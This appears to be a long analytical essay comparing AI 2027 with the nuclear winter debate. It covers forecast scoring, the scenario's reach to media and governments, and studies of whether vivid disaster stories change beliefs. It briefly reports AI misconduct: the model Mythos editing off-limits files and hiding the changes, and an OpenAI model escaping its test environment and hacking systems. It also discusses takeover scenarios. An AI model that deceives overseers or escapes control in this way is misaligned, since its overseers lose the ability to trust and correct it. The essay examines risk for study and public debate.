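### Why good predictions about ability do not confirm the catastrophe

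People have scored only the predictions in *AI 2027* about events before its two endings diverge. Both endings follow from the same coding agents, data centres and revenue, so readers cannot use correct predictions about these to judge whether AI is more likely to kill almost everyone or stay under control. Volcanoes were a similarly limited test of TTAPS, because scientists could not learn from them about the smoke from burning cities.

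Better AI still raises the estimated risk for anyone who already gave the later steps some probability. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that superintelligence arrives by 2035, a 20% chance that people would then lose control of it, and a 50% chance that this would kill everyone. The risk is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 3%. If the events of 2026 raise the first number to 90%, the risk rises to 9%. For a second reader who shares the other estimates but puts loss of control at 1%, the risk rises from 0.15% to 0.45%. Benchmark scores give neither reader a reason to adopt the other's figure for loss of control.

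Evidence about the second step has to come from how AI systems behave. FutureSearch describes two incidents with Mythos. In one, the model broke out of a restricted test environment and emailed a researcher, but the researchers had told it to try, so this is evidence of ability. In the other, it found a way to edit off-limits files and then hid the changes from the record, which nobody had asked it to do. The second incident is evidence that training can produce deceptive behaviour, as the scenario assumes, but it is still far from an AI that pursues its own goals for months and plans its successor.

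A slower pace doesn't refute the prediction of catastrophe either. If superintelligence arrives in 2034 instead of 2027, developers will have seven more years to learn how to control it, which should lower the risk. How much the risk falls depends on how well they use the time, which a timeline model doesn't predict.

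## How AI scenarios reached the public and governments

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* on its website on 3 April 2025. That week, The New York Times ran a column about it by Kevin Roose, which The Star reprinted. Roose had visited the group's Berkeley office a few days earlier, so the group had planned for publicity, as the nuclear winter organisers had in 1983. Readers of the column could open the scenario and the forecasts behind it at once, while *Parade*'s readers had to wait eight weeks for the TTAPS paper.

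### Who checked it

AI Futures Project circulated drafts of the scenario instead of submitting it to a journal. The scenario's website mentions feedback from over 100 people. The project's *About Us* page puts the number at "hundreds" and thanks about 80 of them by name, though some reviewers saw only parts of the text. Those named include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, who publicly recommended the scenario, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has since complained about "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). Being thanked is poor evidence that a reviewer agreed with the scenario, as it was for the physicists Sagan thanked in *Foreign Affairs*.

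The private review did not fix a flaw in the timeline model, whose forecast changed little when its starting point changed. Peter Johnson illustrated this soon after publication with "a sloth with an abacus". In a roundup of reactions, the *AI 2027* team admitted that it had coded the curve in a "quick-and-dirty" way. The team had offered $100 for any error and at least $250 for an argument that would have substantially changed the story. Publishing the code and inviting outsiders to attack it worked better than the private review, but outsiders had no such chance with TTAPS in December 1983.

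The group also runs a four-hour role-playing exercise for 8 to 14 people, set just after a company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The group has run the exercise more than 30 times, or roughly 240 to 420 places in total. That is a small audience, but it has included congressional staff, journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Podcasts, videos and headlines

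In the first few weeks the authors appeared on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show and the legal podcast *Lawfare*, and gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. In May the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat (2025) questioned Kokotajlo in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. A YouTube video by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and makes videos about AI risks, reached by far the largest audience.

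| Warning | Reported audience |
|---|---|
| *Parade* article, 30 October 1983 | More than 10 million homes |
| *AI 2027* website, first few weeks | Almost a million visitors |
| Interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, same period | 166,000 views |
| 80,000 Hours video on *AI 2027*, by December 2025 | 8.9 million views |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation post, September 2026 | Over 110 million views within days |

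The video cost about $160,000 including staff time. 80,000 Hours reported that it had passed 10 million views by March 2026, but the average viewer saw only 29% of it. The producers had no good data on who was watching or whether the video changed what anyone did. Some viewers complained that it was alarmist and too speculative, and that it framed the story as a contest between the United States and China.

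Some newspapers dropped the conditions altogether. In July 2025 the Iowa paper *Cityview* ran the headline "We will all be dead by 2030", which it attributed to a "credentialed forecast". The headline left out the other ending of *AI 2027* and its authors' later median dates. Readers of Sagan's article in *Parade* could miss the "if" in much the same way, but Sagan wrote that article himself, whereas the *AI 2027* team did not write *Cityview*'s headline.

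### What officials read and what the authors wanted

JD Vance, the American vice president, is the most senior official to say he read the scenario. He told Douthat that he was worried and had "actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", meaning Kokotajlo. 80,000 Hours put the clip near the start of its video, according to the transcript in Coconote's *AI 2027 Scenario Overview*. Vance's remark is good evidence that the scenario reached the White House, but it doesn't show that any decision there changed as a result. In September 2026 a Guardian headline described Vance as dismissing AI regulation.

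*AI 2027* did not call for any policy. It described itself as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and declined to endorse many of the choices in either ending. But in April 2025 the Center for AI Policy's *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* cited the scenario in support of the group's recommendations to the Trump administration. This was hardly an independent endorsement, because Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, had founded the group.

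The AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027* sets out the group's own priorities. It proposes that companies log every request a chief executive or president makes to the most powerful AI, so that nobody can secretly use it to seize control, and that they publish the rules they train their models to follow. The United States and China would coordinate through inspectors and through checks built into chips, and would slow development if safety required it.

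A full plan, Plan A, followed in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that it proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries. The blog Planned Obsolescence described the plan as an arms control deal, in which joint regulation would free the United States and China from the fear that the other was cutting corners. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, called it a "wish list" rather than another prediction. The plan is again written as a detailed story, this time to test a policy by working out how it would operate in practice. Lawfare explained this method, which is called "scenario scrutiny".

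Sagan published his case for disarmament within weeks of the TTAPS paper, which made it easy to suspect that he had chosen his physics to support his politics. The AI Futures Project waited 15 months before publishing its full plan, so readers could judge the forecast first. But the plan depends on a deal between Washington and Beijing, the kind of diplomacy that the project had been unable to make realistic in *AI 2027*. Officials in the 1980s objected to Sagan's remedy on similar grounds.

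### Is it fiction or a forecast?

Roose called the scenario "rigorously researched science fiction". Ali Farhadi, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told him that it did not seem "grounded in scientific evidence". Farhadi's criticism is fair for much of the takeoff and the politics, but too sweeping for the forecasts of computing power. Roose worried more about what a dramatic story leaves out, such as a future in which AI is generally well behaved and causes little trouble. Even the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* has a hidden plot, a leak and a narrow escape.

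Kokotajlo's defence, on a Lawfare podcast, was that superintelligence would probably look crazy when it came, and that very few people were thinking about it through concrete stories. This is a good reason to write such stories, but it doesn't help readers judge how much to believe one.

Readers also disagree about what kind of story *AI 2027* is. Steven Novella, a neurologist who writes about science and scepticism, called it a science-fiction worst case in *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026). The label "worst case" is wrong, as it was for the TTAPS baseline, because the scenario's authors thought the race ending more likely than the slowdown. Novella did not think the story likely, but he considered its basic elements plausible and asked whether adding 20 years to the timeline would make anyone feel much better.

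### Marketing and distraction

A more hostile objection is that talk of extinction sells AI. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reports that the technology critic Paris Marx has called apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that exaggerates what the companies' products can do and plays down ordinary harms. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry imposed the story on everyone else. An editorial in Nature argued in 2023 that the idea of an all-powerful AI encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation.

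This is a poor explanation of why *AI 2027* was written. Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he thought it was acting recklessly, and a delay until 2040 would cost the companies a great deal. The scenario could still have encouraged investors, whatever the team intended. The team noted in 2025 that Safe Superintelligence was worth $30 billion without ever having made a product, which suggests that a belief in imminent superintelligence does attract money, but nobody has shown that *AI 2027* added to it. In its roundup of criticism, the team answered objections about China, tariffs and research bottlenecks, but not this one.

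The philosopher Huw Price replied to *Nature*'s editorial with *Big bang, low bar*. He thought the journal had dismissed leading scientists' concerns without comparable expertise on the other side, when the bar for taking such a warning seriously should be low. Sagan had written almost the opposite, that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence. Both can be right, because it takes less evidence to justify investigating a possible catastrophe than announcing one.

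Many of the same critics say that warnings of doom draw attention away from present harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, named data centres and the use of AI in war as examples. The complaint is reasonable if the public has a fixed amount of attention, but worrying about one danger of AI may also lead people to notice others. Survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, are evidence against the complaint.

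### What happens if the dates pass

The year in the title of *AI 2027* puts its authors' credibility at risk. Kokotajlo has said that, in hindsight, the only better name would have been *What Superintelligence Looks Like*. Critics already point to the industry's record of predictions. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) says that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes people less reliable forecasters.

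The authors have accepted some accountability for their forecasts by betting on them. Diego Basch bet them $100 that no AI will reach their superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit staked $800 against their $100 that *AI 2027* will prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, to be judged in April 2028.

The group's note of November 2025 about median dates would have partly protected it from criticism, but its forecasts have since moved back towards the year in the title. On 10 November 2026 it predicted that, on the current path, an AI able to match the researchers at an AI company would arrive in 2027. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo now expects superintelligence that year. If neither arrives in 2027, readers will have much better grounds for discounting his next date than they had when newspapers mocked his revisions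 early in 2026, but the missed date would still be weak evidence that superintelligence is safe.

### The warnings of September 2026

The subject faded from the news despite reaching a wide audience. In the month that the 80,000 Hours video passed 10 million views, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research centre, published *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

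The public debate about extinction started again on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts that his resignation post accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and putting the chance above 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Some people saw the post as a blunder and others as "fear marketing" shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Within days Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called for AI companies and governments to cooperate on the pace of development. Senator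 Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for other senators.

Fortune (2026) called this the first AI warning to become truly mainstream. A second Fortune article (2026) suggested that a similar warning by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton in May 2023 had not done so because most people were still astonished by ChatGPT. Axios noted that by 2026 Americans were already angry about jobs, electricity bills and data centres.

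None of this is good evidence for the influence of *AI 2027*. Coxon and Hubinger drew their authority from where they worked, and the statements that newspapers quoted contained no scenario, date or model. Axios reported that Hinton, whose own estimate is 10 to 20%, told CNN that anyone giving such numbers was "just making a wild guess". The scenario may have had some indirect influence, since its authors had spoken at OpenAI and run exercises with researchers from Anthropic, but nobody has traced it. One later warning is clearly linked to the group's work. In November, Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher who had reviewed *AI 2027*, responded to the group's new forecast by giving perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI would kill people, enslave them or otherwise end normal life within a year.

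In the scenario, the public first learns of the danger from a leaked memo about Agent-4 in October 2027. In reality, the alarm came 13 months earlier and was about what researchers believed rather than what any one system had done.

In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). A single poll cannot show what caused the concern. In 2025, *AI 2027* had predicted that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in 2027, and noted that climate change, which worries many people, had recently got 1%. The 73% and 4% figures could both be right, because the poll measured worry rather than priority.

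On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, 2026). Like the AI Futures Project's plan, the proposal makes progress wait for safety, but it calls for an agreement among companies, not a treaty with China. Amodei had called for a slower pace after the project's plan and before OpenAI's proposal, so the resemblance alone does not show that OpenAI took the idea from the project.

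### Comparisons with nuclear winter

People who compare AI with a nuclear danger usually mean the bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) called nuclear weapons the "obvious analogue" and mentioned earlier proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

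Few people have explicitly compared AI to nuclear winter. The clearest comparison is in *Today's AI Threat*, which Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack wrote for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 2024. They objected to the 2023 statement because it invited people to imagine AI as a sudden blow. According to CISAC, they thought AI was more like a nuclear winter, a disruption that spreads through global systems in complex and uncertain ways, and gave disinformation, political polarisation and fake media as examples.

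Their comparison is about how the harm unfolds. It fits the long middle of *AI 2027*, in which people gradually hand over their institutions, much better than the race ending, in which most people die within hours. Their examples are far milder than a failed harvest across a hemisphere. They do not compare who built the models behind the two warnings, how the estimates changed, or whether the critics were right. Published comparisons of that kind are hard to find, even though both lessons people draw from nuclear winter depend on them.

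## What surveys and experiments show about vivid scenarios

Psychologists and pollsters have tested in several ways whether vivid stories of disaster change minds. Such stories usually get people to think about a danger, at least for a while, but have less effect on how likely people think it is and very little on what they want governments to do. These findings bear on the accusation that Sagan or the AI Futures Project frightened people into false beliefs, which assumes that vivid stories change what people believe.

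### *The Day After*

The best-studied example is *The Day After*, a television film that ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983, three weeks after Sagan's article in *Parade*. About 100 million people watched it. As Overpeck (2012) describes the plot in *‘Remember! It’s Only a Movie!’*, a doctor, a farming family and the crew of a missile base in Kansas and Missouri go about their lives while a crisis in Germany gets worse. Nuclear war follows, and Kansas City burns. Survivors die of radiation sickness, squatters kill the farmer, and in the last scene the dying doctor weeps in the ruins of his home.

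The film was not about nuclear winter. The books and reports that Overpeck names among the screenwriter's sources date from 1977 to 1982, before TTAPS. In one scene the government asks farmers to scrape off their contaminated topsoil and plant again, which would be useless if the ground were frozen. Sagan described nuclear winter in the live discussion that ABC showed afterwards, to a panel that included Henry Kissinger, Robert McNamara, Elie Wiesel and William F. Buckley. The audience research is therefore evidence about vivid disaster stories in general, and only weak evidence about Sagan's theory.

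People on both sides of the nuclear debate expected the film to have a large effect. Groups campaigning for a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties to recruit members, and conservatives feared public hysteria. Nicholas Meyer, the director, said he wanted to "clobber sixty million people over the head". A doctors' group cleared its members' schedules for the next day to help distressed viewers, but few people called the hotlines.

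### What the film changed

Dozens of researchers studied the reaction, and the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed their work for an Institute of Medicine symposium. The table summarises the findings of her review, *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986).

| What researchers measured | Change after the broadcast |
|---|---|
| How often people thought about nuclear war | More often, but the effect faded after several weeks |
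| Expectations about food, shelter, medical care and survivors | Considerably bleaker |
| Worry and hopelessness | Somewhat stronger in several studies, for at least two weeks |
| How likely people thought nuclear war was | Essentially none |
| Views on arms control and defence spending | Essentially none |
| Trust in leaders, and belief that one's own political action could help | Essentially none |
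| Contact with anti-nuclear groups | More, mostly to ask for information |

Fiske cites 14 reports that looked for a change in people's views on nuclear policy, and none found one. A 1970 study of a documentary about Hiroshima and Nagasaki found much the same pattern.

In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) reported national random telephone surveys from the evening of the broadcast, some done before the film and some after it. They found no shift against nuclear weapons. President Reagan unexpectedly gained support, which they compared to the way people rally round the flag in a crisis. Part of the reason may be that George Shultz, the secretary of state, appeared immediately after the film and presented it as an argument for the government's policy.

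The surveys were so close together that hardly anything except the film and the discussion could have caused a difference between them. But newspapers and television had been covering the film for weeks. If that publicity had already changed people's minds, the change would be in both surveys and the comparison would not show it. The surveys also could not detect opinions that took a few days to form.

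Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman interviewed the same people before and after the film, so they could track changes in each person. Viewers thought more about nuclear war and had learned something about its effects, especially if they had little education, but their attitudes hardly changed. Newspaper articles and conversations about the film seemed to matter more than the film itself. That conclusion is less certain, because people who were already worried probably chose to watch and read more. The first interview may also have made some people pay more attention. However, other researchers found that people who had not seen the film also thought more about nuclear war afterwards, which supports the idea that publicity was responsible.

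Another reason for the lack of change is that 77% of Americans already supported a freeze by both superpowers, which left little room for more support. This doesn't explain why people's views on defence spending and their trust in leaders also stayed the same.

Perhaps more surprisingly, such a frightening film did not make nuclear war seem more likely. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, found that Americans' expectation of a nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was already falling when the film and Sagan's article came out. The film may have failed to raise that expectation because it spends little time on how the war starts. *AI 2027* spends most of its length on how the catastrophe comes about, so it could have more effect on how likely readers think the catastrophe is.

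The surveys do not show the change in opinion that some people still credit to the film. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) calls the film successful in affecting both opinion and policy, and suggests that it worked because millions of people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. The paper is right that the film brought attention to nuclear war. Physics World's *The Day After 35 years later* (2018) mentions the claim that it encouraged American politicians to pursue arms treaties. The film could have affected politics without changing opinion, by helping the freeze campaign to recruit and organise, which an opinion survey would hardly detect.

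### How detail makes a forecast more convincing

Each detail a writer adds to a story makes the whole story less likely to come true, because one more thing has to happen, yet readers often judge the more detailed story more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with 115 people at an international conference on forecasting, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

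These numbers cannot both be right. Out of 10,000 possible versions of 1983, the first group expected relations to break down in 14, while the second expected the Soviet Union to invade Poland and relations to break down in 47. Relations break down in all 47 of those, so the first group's number should have been at least 47. Tversky and Kahneman, who published the result in 1983, called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gives the two countries a reason to break off relations, and the analysts apparently judged how well the story held together instead of how likely it was.

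The experiment does not show which group was closer to the truth. Suppose that there was a 1% chance of an invasion, that an invasion would have had a 40% chance of ending relations, and that without one the chance was 0.1%. The total chance of a suspension would then be

0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.5%

On these figures, the second group was about right, and the first group's estimate was too low because it had not thought of Poland. This supports the argument on the *AI 2027* website that working through a whole story reveals things people would otherwise miss. But readers who learn of a new route to disaster should raise their estimate of the disaster's probability by no more than the probability of that route. A gripping story can easily persuade them to raise it further.

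People make the mistake less often when they estimate a number of people instead of a percentage. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 65% of participants made it when estimating what percentage of men fitted each description, but only 25% made it when estimating how many out of 100 men did.

The same problem affects surveys of experts. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) criticises a survey built around detailed scenarios of AI progress. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms every human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The chance of all this happening cannot be higher than the chance of its least likely part, but an expert who is thinking of the general pace of progress may give a much higher number. The critic also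 points to an earlier survey on existential risk by the same institute, in which a change of wording altered people's estimates by a factor of 750,000, the difference between 5% and one in 15 million. When wording matters this much, a small shift in people's estimates after reading a story is hard to interpret.

### Multiplying the steps

Sceptics often reply to a detailed scenario by multiplying its steps. If a story needs ten things to happen and each has an 80% chance, the chance of the whole story is

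0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11%, even though every step seemed likely. This is a useful correction for readers who find each page of a story plausible and conclude that the ending is too.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) treats the case for AI catastrophe as a chain of this kind, whose three links are an intelligence explosion, superintelligence, and lethal misalignment. The paper summarises *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book as claiming that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. This overstates both, since Lifland thought that even a misaligned AI would probably leave some people alive, and the book gave no dates.

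If an argument has three steps, each with a probability of 80%, their combined probability is 51%. Dividing the same argument into ten steps at 80% each lowers that to 11%, although the event is no less likely. To keep the combined probability at 51%, each of the ten steps would need a probability of about 94%. People rarely raise the probabilities enough when they divide an argument into more steps, so a sceptic can make almost any event look unlikely by adding steps.

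The 11% also assumes that the steps are independent, or that each 80% already takes the earlier steps into account. Steps in a real story usually have common causes. Suppose that AI progress will turn out to be either fast or slow, with even odds, and that each step has a 95% chance if it is fast and 65% if it is slow. Each step considered alone still has an 80% chance. But the chance of all ten is

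½ × 0.95¹⁰ + ½ × 0.65¹⁰ ≈ 0.31

which is almost three times as high. By the time nine steps have happened, the tenth has a 94% chance, because nine in a row would be strong evidence that progress is fast.

The American forecaster Nate Silver made this mistake in a well-known forecast from August 2015. He listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him roughly even odds at each, and put his overall chance at about 2%. Trump cleared all six. A candidate who survives the first few hurdles is probably stronger than he looked, so Silver should have given him higher odds at the later ones.

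An ending can also be much more likely than any one story that leads to it, if other stories end the same way. If there were six independent routes to a catastrophe, each with an 11% chance, the chance of at least one would be about half. Routes to an AI catastrophe share some steps, such as the development of superhuman AI, so the total would be lower. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is therefore a good way to judge *AI 2027* as a story, but not to judge the general danger. Multiplication also suits AI scenarios better than nuclear winter, where most of the links are amounts rather than events that either happen or don't.

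### Imagination, vividness and fear

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the American presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. His 1978 paper reported that each group thought the outcome it had imagined was more likely than the other group did. This is probably the best laboratory evidence for the worry that scenarios mislead readers. But the two outcomes of an election are familiar and easy to picture, and *The Day After* did not make nuclear war seem more likely, even with weeks of publicity.

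The evidence that vividness itself persuades people is weak. In 1982 Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed experiments that compared concrete language with dull language, text with and without pictures, and video with print. Most found little or no difference in people's judgements. The main exception was that one person's story often persuaded people more than statistics did. Taylor and Thompson also suggested that vividness might help when several messages compete for attention. Laboratory studies rarely reproduce that situation, because participants have to read whatever they are given. This may be why a dramatic film can get people across a country talking about nuclear war without changing their views.

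Recent experiments are consistent with the review. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) tested an AI-generated video about international politics against a short text, a long text, and a long text with pictures. The video did not produce the strongest feelings, although the researchers had expected it to. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans articles that described AI either in human terms, such as how it "thinks", or as a set of mechanisms. The wording had little or no immediate effect on readers' beliefs.

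A story about the reader's own life may work better. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write about how their lives would change under different policies. They tested it on cuts to science funding with 1,007 people and on attacks on satellites with 894. Users felt closer to the risk than people who had read an expert's account of it, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, which means that the average user felt closer than about 64% of those readers. Compared with people who wrote about something unrelated, users felt closer by 0.80 and 0.90 standard deviations, so reading the expert's account was enough to produce roughly half of the gain. However, people can feel close to a risk without thinking it likely, and the system would work equally well for an exaggerated risk.

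Frightening messages influence people, at least on matters such as health. The largest meta-analysis of fear appeals, which Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published in 2015, covered 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people. On average, the messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect. They worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger, and when people had to act only once, such as by getting vaccinated.

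Most people have no action like that to take against nuclear war or superintelligence. Powell notes that Sagan's article in *Parade* came with a box headed "Something you can do", which asked readers to write to Reagan and the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov. Powell finds this remedy strikingly small for the size of the problem. Fiske found that anti-nuclear activists differed from other people mainly in thinking about nuclear war often and believing that citizens could help to prevent it.

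A warning without a remedy may even discourage people. Powell describes a 1986 study by Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman, who analysed surveys of American high school seniors from 1975 to 1984. Students who often worried about nuclear war tended to be more interested in government and more willing to take part in politics. Students who expected humanity to be annihilated tended to be less interested, and more of them felt worthless and cut off from their communities. The two attitudes were unrelated. The surveys cannot show whether fear of annihilation made students withdraw or whether unhappy students were quicker to expect the worst. But campaigners who want people to act have good reason not to present a catastrophe as almost certain.

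### Experiments with warnings about AI

No published experiment seems to have tested *AI 2027* on readers. The closest is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of AI experts. Each expert read one of four texts: an argument by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay on dangerous technologies, an ordinary news article about AI, or part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid scenario of the near future. The groups did not differ significantly in how their views changed. One participant dismissed the reading as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." But only 87 of the 111 participants reached the final questions, about 22 for each text, so Field could have reliably detected only a very large effect.

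Members of the public seem easier to persuade. In a separate part of their study, Hou and colleagues gave 97 people a packet of articles on severe dangers from AI, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, readers had a much worse opinion of AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they had not. Readers also had less confidence in safety testing, but this result is less reliable because the questions about it were different before and after the reading. The evidence was inconclusive on whether readers became more worried about losing control of AI, the main danger in *AI 2027*.

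In the pilot study *Effective AI Outreach*, participants read about catastrophic risks for an average of three minutes, and 79% then said they had become more concerned. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts, asked people for a probability of catastrophe before and after they read an argument. About 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. Asking before and after is the better method because people who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher wants.

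AI Impacts found that counterarguments made a large difference. In an early round with 40 people, each argument came with objections, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. When AI Impacts removed the objections, estimates rose slightly overall. A story like *AI 2027* rarely lists objections, so it may persuade people more than a balanced account would. AI Impacts was surprised that the argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners use it constantly. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand did best.

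The largest shift came from a live event. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk Soares gave about his book with Yudkowsky. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from ranges and the median moved up by one range.

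| How familiar people were with the subject | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderately | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| Very | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Newcomers were therefore much easier to persuade than people who already knew the arguments. The study had no comparison group, and only 89 of about 180 people completed both surveys. Those who came were already far more worried than most AI researchers, whose median estimate in a 2023 survey was 5%. One of the two people who ran the study also gave the talk, but the audience heard objections from the host, Greg Kestin, during a long conversation that was part of it.

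Changing the date of a threat seems to make little difference to how much it alarms people. In March 2024 researchers at UC Merced told different groups of Americans that experts expected AI capable of taking their jobs to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. People who heard 2026 were not significantly more alarmed than those who heard 2060. If this also applies to catastrophes, the year in the title of *AI 2027* may have brought it publicity without making readers much more afraid.

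Scenarios may also change what people expect governments to do. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an experiment in which about half of 42 participants first imagined being an American president who learns of a Chinese breakthrough in AI. They may have come to expect more cooperation between the two countries as a result. But all the participants came from one online group, so the result is little more than an idea for a larger study.

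### Do warnings of extinction hide present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi tested the complaint about distraction in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to human survival. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items as if they came from the New York Times.

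The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the first experiment, concern about what AI could do in these areas rose by 0.18 points. The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result was of borderline statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI more likely to cause the immediate harms than the catastrophic ones.

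This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people worry less about other problems. It is weaker evidence about the effects of a long story or months of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it also does not cover institutions. A foundation with a fixed budget or a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose between subjects, even if the public can worry about both.

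In another version of the distraction argument, talk of extinction creates hype, hype attracts investment, and present harms then get less attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each of these steps. For the first, it suggests the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused the investment and fast development then led more people to worry about extinction. Survey experiments cannot settle this because they measure what readers think, not where investors put their money.

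### Which warnings people say would move them to act

Campaigners have also tested which messages about AI would motivate people to act. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 short messages on six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages, by picking the ones that would most and least motivate them to do something, such as sign a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

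Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond weakly to dangers outside their own experience. They think this is why *AI 2027* got media attention but feels unrealistic to many readers. The explanations are plausible, but the survey did not test them, and none of its messages was a detailed scenario. The ranking shows only that other messages did better, so the one in last place may still persuade some people. What people say would move them to act can also differ from what does.

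Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that the order of the points in a message matters. In July and August 2026 the firm ran focus groups in which participants recorded their reactions on a dial as they listened. The version that worked with men and women on both the left and the right began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. It then described a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked other systems, and ended with future catastrophe. *AI 2027* follows a broadly similar order, from clumsy AI assistants to lost jobs to the end of humanity.
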